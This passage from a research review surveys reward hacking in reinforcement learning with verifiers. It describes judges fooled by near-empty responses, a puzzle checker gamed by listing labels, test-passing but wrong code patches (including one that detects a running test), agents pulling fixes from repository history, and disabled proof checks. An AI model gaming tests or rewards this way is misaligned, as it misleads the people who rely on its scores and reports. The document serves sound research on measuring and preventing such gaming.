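In a separate test of deliberately misleading answers, the fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time and the original judge accepted them 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. This is doubtful, because the same starting model learned to write a lone brace when the fine-tuned judge rewarded it. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since a policy must first happen to sample such a response and the judge must accept it. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which training with one judge collapsed in five of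 ten runs that differed only in their random seeds.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar fault when one of their training runs failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted.

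Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, Llama-3-70B 80.6% and GPT-4o 14.6%. An ordinary audit would have missed the problem, because the Qwen judge agreed closely with human graders on normal responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

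Larger judges were not always safer. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and gave fairly few false positives, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty responses. Asking the 7-billion-parameter judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised its average false positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The prompt also had a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed the 72-billion-parameter judge only the response and the reference answer, its false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. One possible explanation is that when the prompt includes an easy question, the judge solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and treats that answer as the response's.

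Prompts may also explain why Huang and colleagues found a false positive rate of only 0.4% when they tested the same 72-billion-parameter model with empty symbols. They added the question to the prompt for their fine-tuned judges, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason the policy could exploit one of them. Judges and prompts therefore need to be tested in combination.

Zhao and colleagues trained a more robust judge by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to its training data. The new judge's average false positive rate on the ten empty responses was 0.1%, and it agreed with humans as well as before. But those ten attacks were fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new responses.

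### A logic checker that accepts a list of labels

Models can also exploit exact verification rules that check the wrong property. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the answer labels every train in the puzzle correctly, so a model can pass by listing them individually, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", and so on.

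A second checker closes this loophole by renaming the trains and cars before it tests the answer. The rule about red cars still passes, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. This check doesn't need a reference answer or a judge.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the true reward rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the true reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. Because nothing else differed between the runs, this is strong evidence that the loophole caused the shortcut, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

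### Leaky unit tests that did little measurable harm

Unit tests that accept faulty programs seem to offer the same opportunity. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured their effect in a preregistered experiment, with the main comparison and the criterion for success fixed before the data existed. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP programming tasks. In one arm, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other from an extended set of about 105 per task. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps.

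The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points compared with the extended ones. But on 292 new tasks, policies trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the extended tests, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The one-sided upper limit on this deficit was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5.

Training improved both arms by less than three points on new MBPP tasks and less than two on HumanEval+, a second set of programming problems, for a combined average of about two points. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the experiment rules out severe harm but not a loss that is substantial relative to the gain from training.

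The new tasks also could not reveal mistakes that the policy had learned only on its training tasks, but the results on those tasks are reassuring. Over the whole of training, 50.0% of the programs from the arm with the original tests passed both sets of tests, and 50.4% of those from the other arm passed the extended tests.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. An audit before training largely predicted which tasks would produce these false positives. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each task's share of false positives during training. On flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

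Several further findings are exploratory, because the analyses were not part of the original plan:

- A review of all 2,821 rewarded false positives found that only 47.6% were really wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extended tests, invalid inputs or time limits.
- The untrained models already produced most of the recurrent wrong outputs. This suggests that the tests let existing mistakes through and that training did not teach new ones.
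- On new tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, the policies that trained with the original tests were 1.60 points behind (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82). In a second model the difference went the other way, so this may be chance.

The experimenter repeated the design with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, each with just over one billion parameters. The audit again predicted where false positives would appear. In new runs of 800 steps, the share of the reward that came from false positives did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek result is good evidence against growth over that period, but a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

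### What separates the harmful cases from the harmless

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of reward hacking in RLVR, one in which policies inherit it from the base model and another in which training amplifies it. The leaky-test results fit inheritance, while the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw and the widening gap in the logic puzzles fit amplification. The difference seems to depend on whether the policy reaches a trigger, whether the rewarded behaviour conflicts with the task, and how often honest attempts earn a reward.

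A model can more easily learn a trigger that works on many questions. An opening such as "Solution" can fool a judge on any question, so every group in which it appears can reinforce the same habit. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one task usually gets no reward on another, which may be why faulty programs persisted without spreading. On the most persistent source of false positives in the leaky-test experiment, the 55 programs that the review confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not settled on a single exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* likewise attributes, in its full title, both the suppression and the amplification of hacking to sharing between prompts.

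A policy also needs time and luck to find a trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

The second condition is how much producing the trigger interferes with solving the problem. The policy can say "Certainly" and still do the sum, but a response that is only a colon can't contain a solution. Faulty programs that pass a few tests are an intermediate case. They read as honest attempts, and writing them takes most of the skills that correct programs need, so rewarding them may still improve the policy's programming. A conflict between producing the trigger and solving the problem doesn't always cause a collapse, because the policy may use a shortcut only on questions that it can't solve.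 In the logic puzzles, the true reward levelled off but did not fall.

Reward for correct responses matters because an incorrect response that the verifier accepts has the most influence in a group with no correct response. If a policy is right 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one, compared with 0.4% if it is right 50% of the time.

Helff and colleagues found a matching pattern in released models. Of the 498 shortcuts they counted, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. But failing to solve puzzles honestly was not enough to produce shortcuts. With little time to reason, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini solved only 8% of the hardest puzzles and never used the shortcut of listing labels. More reasoning helped the model find both the rule and the loophole. It then solved 44% of those puzzles honestly and used the shortcut on another 24%.

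## Audits of verifiers in use and reports from model developers

An auditor collects or constructs responses of known correctness, runs a verifier on them and counts the wrong verdicts. This gives error rates for verifiers in use, but auditors usually don't train a policy. Developers' reports describe training runs, but most don't include a matching run with a better verifier.

### Equivalent answers that mathematics checkers reject

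Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rewrite that a verifier rejects is a false negative, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
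| Numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes that left no verdict |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows show two settings of the same library, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it was built to handle. They also don't predict error rates in training, since models don't produce every rewrite equally often. A policy can learn to leave out a full stop, so many of these errors would probably only delay learning.

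The second checker also had a systematic false positive. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. Egashira and colleagues tested the same tolerance in their arithmetic experiment, and it was the only one that did not make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapse.

### Wrong patches that pass software tests

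SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which succeeds if it passes the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 of these bugs that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the real fixes on additional inputs. For 22.4% of the bugs, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the real fix. One patch skipped the faulty behaviour only when it detected that a particular test was running.

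With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure was 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the real fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 21.8% of tasks. Both attackers had seen part of the real fix. When Rajan hid it from Sonnet 5.5, the figures fell to 32.0% for any difference and 10.2% for differences on described inputs. In that condition, 31% of the supposed exploits were the real fix.

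These rates are for a deliberate attacker, which may get far more past the tests than an ordinary model does. Rajan also had a language model review patches that had passed their tests and entered public training data, though no person checked its judgements. It reviewed 873 patches from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B that differed in text from the real fix, and judged 6.9% to be wrong. The figure was 5.4% in the R2E-Gym data and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

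The lower rates can't be assumed to hold during reinforcement learning either, because the models that wrote these patches were not being rewarded for exploiting loopholes at the time. A policy in training could move from the lower rates towards the higher ones if it found a loophole that worked on many tasks.

### How errors change with the model being judged

An error rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another model. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The judge's J was therefore at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one.

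A strong model's errors are harder to notice because it is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, whereas weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips. Wrongful rejections depended more on the problem than on the model that wrote the answer. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong.

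A larger share of the accepted solutions can be correct even when J is lower, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution, and the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Then 57% of the accepted solutions from the weaker model are correct, compared with 83% from the stronger one.

Rule-based checkers, which do have a reference answer, make the opposite error and reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers accepted only 78% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on Skywork-OR1, a difficult mathematics dataset. On general science questions, one widely used checker accepted only 47% of correct answers. The researchers explain that strong models solve more of the questions with complicated answers, which the rules handle badly. A checker's false negative rate can therefore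 rise as a policy improves, even if its rules stay the same.

Both comparisons are between different models, but the question for RLVR is how one policy changes over a training run. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that comes closer, in which a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. The share showed no such trend with a strong grader.

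### Are the errors within a group independent?

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, and averaging reduces the effect of wrong verdicts most when they are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight Qwen2.5-1.5B responses to mathematics questions. Xin estimated the intraclass correlation ρ of the errors at 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). A ρ of 0 means that errors in the same group are no more alike than errors in different groups, and a ρ of 1 means that the verdicts in each group are either all wrong or all right.

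A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53} = 1.70$$

The share of wrong verdicts in a group of eight varies as much as it would with 1.7 independent verdicts. If the correlation between verdicts stayed the same, increasing the group to 64 responses would raise the effective number of independent verdicts to only 1.86.

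One explanation is that responses to the same question give the answer in the same form. If the answer contains a square root that the checker can't read, several of the eight responses will probably fail for the same reason. Consistent with this, the correlation was 0.69 for answers with roots and 0.47 for fractions, but about zero for answers with units written as text.

Question difficulty could instead explain the correlation. Suppose one question in ten is difficult, and a checker misjudges 55% of the responses to those questions and none of the responses to the others. Even if its errors are random within each difficult question, the correlation across all questions is 0.52. Sorting answers by form removes only part of this effect, because some forms belong to harder questions. Xin acknowledges that the study can't separate the two explanations.

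If errors on a given question are independent, a larger group of responses averages them out during training, leaving that question's own J. But if the responses fail together because of their form, a larger group repeats the same error.

It is also unclear what the 0.53 measures. Xin calculated it from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels, and does not say when a verdict counts as an error. If the calculation included rejections of wrong answers, the figure would partly reflect how consistently the model solves each question.

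The correlation between errors does not measure how much harm they do. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, errors shared by a whole group did less damage than separate ones. But they drew new errors each time, whereas a verifier that cannot read a square root fails the same way whenever the question returns.

Xin also recalculated the advantages with four rule-based checkers. For any two of them, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response that one checker would reinforce and the other would discourage. The choice among these checkers therefore rarely changed the direction of an update, although all four could make the same mistakes.

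### Defective tests and reward hacking in developers' reports

Software tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

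OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% rate of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the other 362 tasks may contain more. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one case, the model recalled in its reasoning the project's release notes, which named the parameter that the tests required. Training on such a task would reward a policy for recalling the original project but not for writing an equally correct independent fix.

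OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, mainly because their tests are too strict or check too little, or because their descriptions are incomplete. The highest pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

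Similar defects occur in training data. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the data company Snowflake and three universities, examined 17,861 software tasks from three public training sets. All had passed the usual validation, in which the tests must fail on the original code and pass on the real fix. For 30% of the tasks, a plausible but wrong patch still earned the full reward.

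They also describe a fault that appeared while training their policy, an agent that called tools to read and edit files. The surrounding software helped the agent continue after badly formed calls, and if the final patch passed, training reinforced those calls too. One training run collapsed by its 11th pass through the tasks. The researchers then gave no reward to attempts with invalid calls, but the program that read the calls silently repaired some of them, and format errors returned as a later training run began to collapse at the 42nd pass. A training run in which they also checked the raw output did not collapse. Other instabilities affected these training runs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

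An agent may also find the solution instead of working it out. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen model got the answer from the repository's stored history, the internet or the hidden tests in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro. When they removed the history and blocked internet access, they found no such cases, and the pass rate fell from 65% to 50%. They used the same restrictions in training. Without them, a policy could learn a general habit of running a command that reveals the fix, because a command that works in one repository might work in many others.

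Reward hacking may have consequences beyond the task. Rajan cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, as evidence that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to broader misalignment. Accuracy on a coding benchmark would not measure that misalignment.

Model judges also make errors when used to audit verifiers. DeepSeek's developers kept learned reward models out of reasoning training because policies had exploited them. Liu and colleagues used a language model to audit tasks, but required it to run patches against the tests before deciding whether those tests were too loose. Rajan's results support this caution. When a language model wrote new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those tests rejected the real fix. After Rajan removed these tests, a model judge said that a test blocked an exploit in 42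 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was wrong in 16 of them.

### Formal proof checkers as rewards

Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, but not about whether the theorem is the intended one. Suppose a theorem should concern integers greater than 3 and less than 5, but the author swaps the two numbers. No integer is greater than 5 and less than 3, so any claim about such integers is true and has a trivial proof. If a mistake instead makes the theorem false, no proof exists, and even a perfect solution to the intended problem earns no reward.

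Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements and unprovable ones. The program that runs Lean can also have loopholes. In one of Rajan's tests of a different benchmark, an attacker passed a task by using a custom proof command that disabled the kernel's type check.

The harm from a badly stated theorem depends partly on whether a person or a model wrote it. If people write the theorems before training, a mistake acts like a wrong entry in an answer key and directly affects only its own question. If a model translates answers into Lean during training, the policy might learn to phrase its answers in ways that produce trivial theorems, and so earn false rewards on many questions.

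Gupta and Joshi describe a system of this second kind, *JURY-RL*, which rewards the policy's most common answer if a pipeline can translate it into Lean and prove it. The pipeline's precision was 84.5%, so about one approval in six was wrong. Yet one model trained with these rewards averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. The two methods also gave roughly equal results for two other models. This is good evidence that a formal check can work as a reward despite translation errors, at least when the policy does not learn to exploit them.

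### Improvement without a comparison run

Models have improved greatly when trained with verifiers that have faults like these. Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on R2E-Gym with the original tests, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. This gain and the much larger one by DeepSeek-R1's precursor are strong evidence against the threshold reading of "barrier".

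The model's 62% score doesn't show how much the faults in the tests affected training. With better tests, the same model might have reached 62% sooner, ended at 70%, or done no better. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so the record can't settle the question. Developers also have more reason to publish a successful recipe than a failed one, so their reports may understate how often training collapses.

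A fall in performance is equally hard to interpret without a comparison. In another run by Liu and colleagues, the score dropped by 8.6 points after its peak while the reported training reward hardly changed. They found that the model was forgetting tasks it had mastered, although the pattern looked like over-optimisation. They had stopped training on these tasks and counted each as a permanent success, so the reported reward hid the forgetting. When they retested a sample of these tasks, the model's average reward on them had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.85.

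Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that most developers' reports lack. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks whose tests were too loose, then trained the four-billion-parameter model once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The run with stronger tests scored 59.1% at step 200, while the run with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. During training, however, the run with the original tests had apparently mastered more of its tasks by step 250 (40.9%, compared with 29.0% for the other run).

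If both runs started from about 47.4%, loose tests cut the gain by roughly 30%, from nearly 12 points to about 8. Each condition had only one run, so part of the difference may be chance, and longer training might have narrowed it. The effect is also larger than it would be in ordinary data, because every task in this comparison had loose tests, compared with 30% of the original pool.

The result is compatible with the preregistered experiment on short programs. Training gained only about two points in that experiment, so losing 30% of the gain would have been a drop of about 0.6 points, within the experiment's upper limit of 0.75.

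Even this comparison may understate the harm. SWE-bench Verified uses the same kind of tests as the training tasks, and Rajan's audit shows that some of these tests accept wrong patches. A policy that learns to write incomplete fixes during training can therefore also get credit for some of them in the final evaluation.

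## How far the results carry to other tasks and larger models, and how to test it

Researchers have studied verifier errors mostly in Qwen models and on mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi found 58 studies published up to September 2026. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models had probably memorised common test problems, so this evidence may overstate how well policies learn from faulty rewards. Several central results also come from a single run. Only seven studies tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

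### Agent tasks and rubrics

The survey found no training studies of verifier errors in agent tasks. Liu and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing loose and strengthened software tests, but they ran each condition once.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied the rules that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. A policy with four billion parameters had to explain such decisions by citing the facts behind them, such as the user's role or the tool requested. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so a program can work out exactly which facts matter in each one and score every explanation without error. The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with either this exact reward or a degraded version, and measured the true score throughout. The true score before training was 0.731.

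| What the training reward measured | How often it prefers the worse of two explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact relevance of the cited facts | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Only whether the stated decision was right | 50% | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.667 |
| The share of relevant facts cited | 13% | 0.692 |

The last two rewards don't penalise irrelevant facts, so the policy learned to add them. In one late response, it cited eight facts when only three determined the decision. The reward for a correct decision is useless for ranking explanations, but it did less damage. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so responses in a group usually got the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. As in the experiments with planted triggers, the error rate alone did not predict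 the harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different training software and with models from two developers. The reward for citing enough facts lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the loss varied, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation failed. The direction of an effect may therefore carry over to new settings better than its size, at least among models of about four billion parameters.

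Rubrics, lists of criteria for grading open-ended answers, add another source of error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions. Their weak medical grader gave more wrong credits as training went on. The policy trained with a strong grader avoided this growth but still got worse in other respects. When three leading language models judged by the rubric, they preferred its medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

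On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07, but its factual correctness fell by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, an imbalance that a better grader can't correct.

### Why tolerance could rise or fall with scale

Before training, a larger model usually gives more correct responses, so they make up more of what a faulty verifier accepts. On Moya and colleagues' artificial task, accuracy kept rising when few of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. But developers tend to give stronger models harder questions. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained each model only on problems it had solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts. If a large and a small model are each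 right 30% of the time on their own training questions, the larger one starts with no advantage.

Large training runs also average over more verdicts, which reduces the effect of random errors but not of recurring ones. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that even for random errors, the benefit of increasing the number of responses per question has limits.

*Wrong the Same Way* gives another reason for tolerance to rise. It trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication questions, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each. The verifier's false positive rate therefore stayed the same while the experimenters varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of rewarded responses were wrong. When every question had a different accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached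 97.4%. When all 64 questions had the same one, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%.

The difference arises because one network answers all the questions. Each question on which the verifier accepts a mistake makes that mistake more likely elsewhere, and each question on which it rejects the mistake makes it less likely. To a first approximation, the change in the log-odds of the mistake against the correct answer is proportional to

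$$u - V$$

where $V$ is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. To find $u$, take the model's probability of making the mistake on each question, and calculate what share of the total falls on questions where the verifier accepts it. (The full formula also weights questions by how strongly they influence one another.) If $u$ is 60%, the mistake spreads while the policy passes 40% of the time and recedes once it passes 90% of the time. A more capable policy with a higher pass rate should therefore suppress more of these errors. A phrase that fools a judge on every question has a $u$ of 100%, so a high pass rate does not protect against it.

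The formula leaves out part of the update, and the outcome also depended on training settings. With the shared mistake and three times the learning rate, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average.

Tolerance may also fall with scale because a rare trigger is more likely to appear in a long run. Training the precursor of DeepSeek-R1 took about 5.3 million responses. If a policy produces a trigger once in a million responses, the trigger would have had a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in that run. The chance is 2% in a run with about 20,000 responses, like those in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. One appearance may not be enough for training to reinforce the trigger, but small experiments will miss many triggers that appear in large runs.

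Helff and colleagues' results on puzzles suggest that stronger models may also find loopholes that weaker ones can't. Stronger models also give more complicated correct answers, which rule-based checkers reject more often.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same concern. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a crudely specified proxy can improve on current performance. Neither result gives a threshold in model parameters. Both also concern an agent that finds the best policy for its proxy, whereas GRPO changes a starting policy in small steps and may never reach the best one.

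### Early measurements with learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of policy size before RLVR existed. They treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised policies against these imperfect proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell, following the formula

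$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold reward is back at its starting level when $d$ is about 2.7 times as large.

In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d$ = 4.5 to $d$ = 10.3 and raises the peak gold reward from 1.8 to 3.1. A better proxy therefore allows much more optimisation before the gold reward declines.

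The policy's size mattered less. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar. The larger policy gained less but started from a higher gold reward. They tested only these two sizes and warned against extrapolating, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

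*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a less reassuring result with agents in simulated environments. As the agents' models grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, sometimes suddenly. Longer training and finer control over actions also lowered the true reward. This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal distances from their starting points. A larger model's true reward could peak at the same distance, but the model could then move further past that point.

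*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that some crude forms of over-optimisation may decrease with scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that how far a policy can safely move from its starting point must also depend on how many comparisons were used to produce the proxy. All of this work concerns learned rewards for human preferences, so it can suggest what to expect from exploitable verifiers but can't give numbers for them.

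### Larger policies with the same faulty reward

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the closest test for RLVR, training Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same medical questions, with the same weak grader and settings. They looked at criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, the three reference judges unanimously rejected about 39% of these criteria, whatever the policy's size. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points in all three runs. The larger policies earned higher scores from the reference judges, so size improved the answers but did not slow the growth in wrong credits.

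Each policy size had only one run, and the larger policies trained for fewer steps. The reference judges' score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy and step 200 for the middle one, then declined. For the largest policy, it peaked at step 400, the last checkpoint, so the experiment can't show whether it would also have declined with more training.

Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries shows that wrong answer keys can harm models with up to 685 billion parameters. It can't isolate the effect of size, because the models came from different families and some use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, uses about five billion. Zhu and Kang also used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might give a different result.

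Rahman and colleagues' work suggests that what a model learned beforehand can matter as much as its size. They replaced correct answers in the key with each model's own most common wrong answer. When up to 30% of the key was wrong, most models did almost as well as with a clean key. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept improving even when 70% was wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs, did noticeably worse from 50%. (Zhu and Kang measured losses at lower rates, but a policy can keep improving and still end below the clean run.)

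Rahman and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked examples with explicit reasoning, before applying RLVR. When 70% of the answers in the key were wrong, this model improved substantially, while the same-sized standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or declined. A comparison between a small model from one developer and a large one from another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

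### How many problems and runs a comparison needs

Many claims that errors are harmless rest on tests too small to support them. Plesner and colleagues' clean policies scored about 89% on 90 validation problems. If we treat this score as a pass rate $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen problems, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{90}} = 0.033$$

or 3.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of 6.5 points in either direction. (Their score gives credit for partly correct programs, so the real margin is probably somewhat smaller.) The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so a margin of one point requires $1.96^2 \times 0.89 \times 0.11 / 0.01^2$, or about 3,800 problems. A year's AIME set of 30 problems has a standard error of 9 points when a policy solves half of them.

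Suppose a clean policy solves 80 of 90 problems and a noisy one solves 76, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the loss runs from −5.5 to 14.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but almost any loss would be non-significant with few enough problems. The interval also includes a loss of 14 points, so the result is no evidence that the policies perform equally well.

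Because both policies answered the same problems, a paired test can compare them problem by problem. If the noisy policy failed five problems that the clean one solved, and solved one that the clean one failed, the other 84 give no evidence about which is better. Pairing would then narrow the interval for the difference in accuracy to between −0.8 and 9.7 points, with no extra problems. If two equally accurate policies disagree at this rate, reducing the margin of error to one point takes about 2,600 problems with pairing and 7,500 without.

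To show equivalence, experimenters have to choose the largest loss they would consider unimportant, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. They need to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that fits the interval. The margin should also reflect how much the model gains from training. A one-point loss is small compared with the 40 points gained in Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, but it is half of the two points gained in the experiment with leaky tests.

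With 2,600 paired problems, the confidence interval extends about one point on either side of the observed difference, so any observed loss pushes it past a one-point margin. Even if the noisy policy is as good as the clean one, the test therefore has only about a 50% chance of ruling out a one-point loss. Raising this chance to 80% takes about 5,200 problems.

Adding problems can't make up for too few training runs, because final scores vary from run to run. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, final scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With that variation, four runs per condition give a margin of error of about 2.2 points on the difference between two conditions, and reducing it to one point takes about 15 runs per condition. Each run used about 64 GPU-hours, so the 30 runs for two conditions would take about 1,900. More runs also can't correct for a small or unrepresentative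 set of problems, so an experiment needs enough of both.

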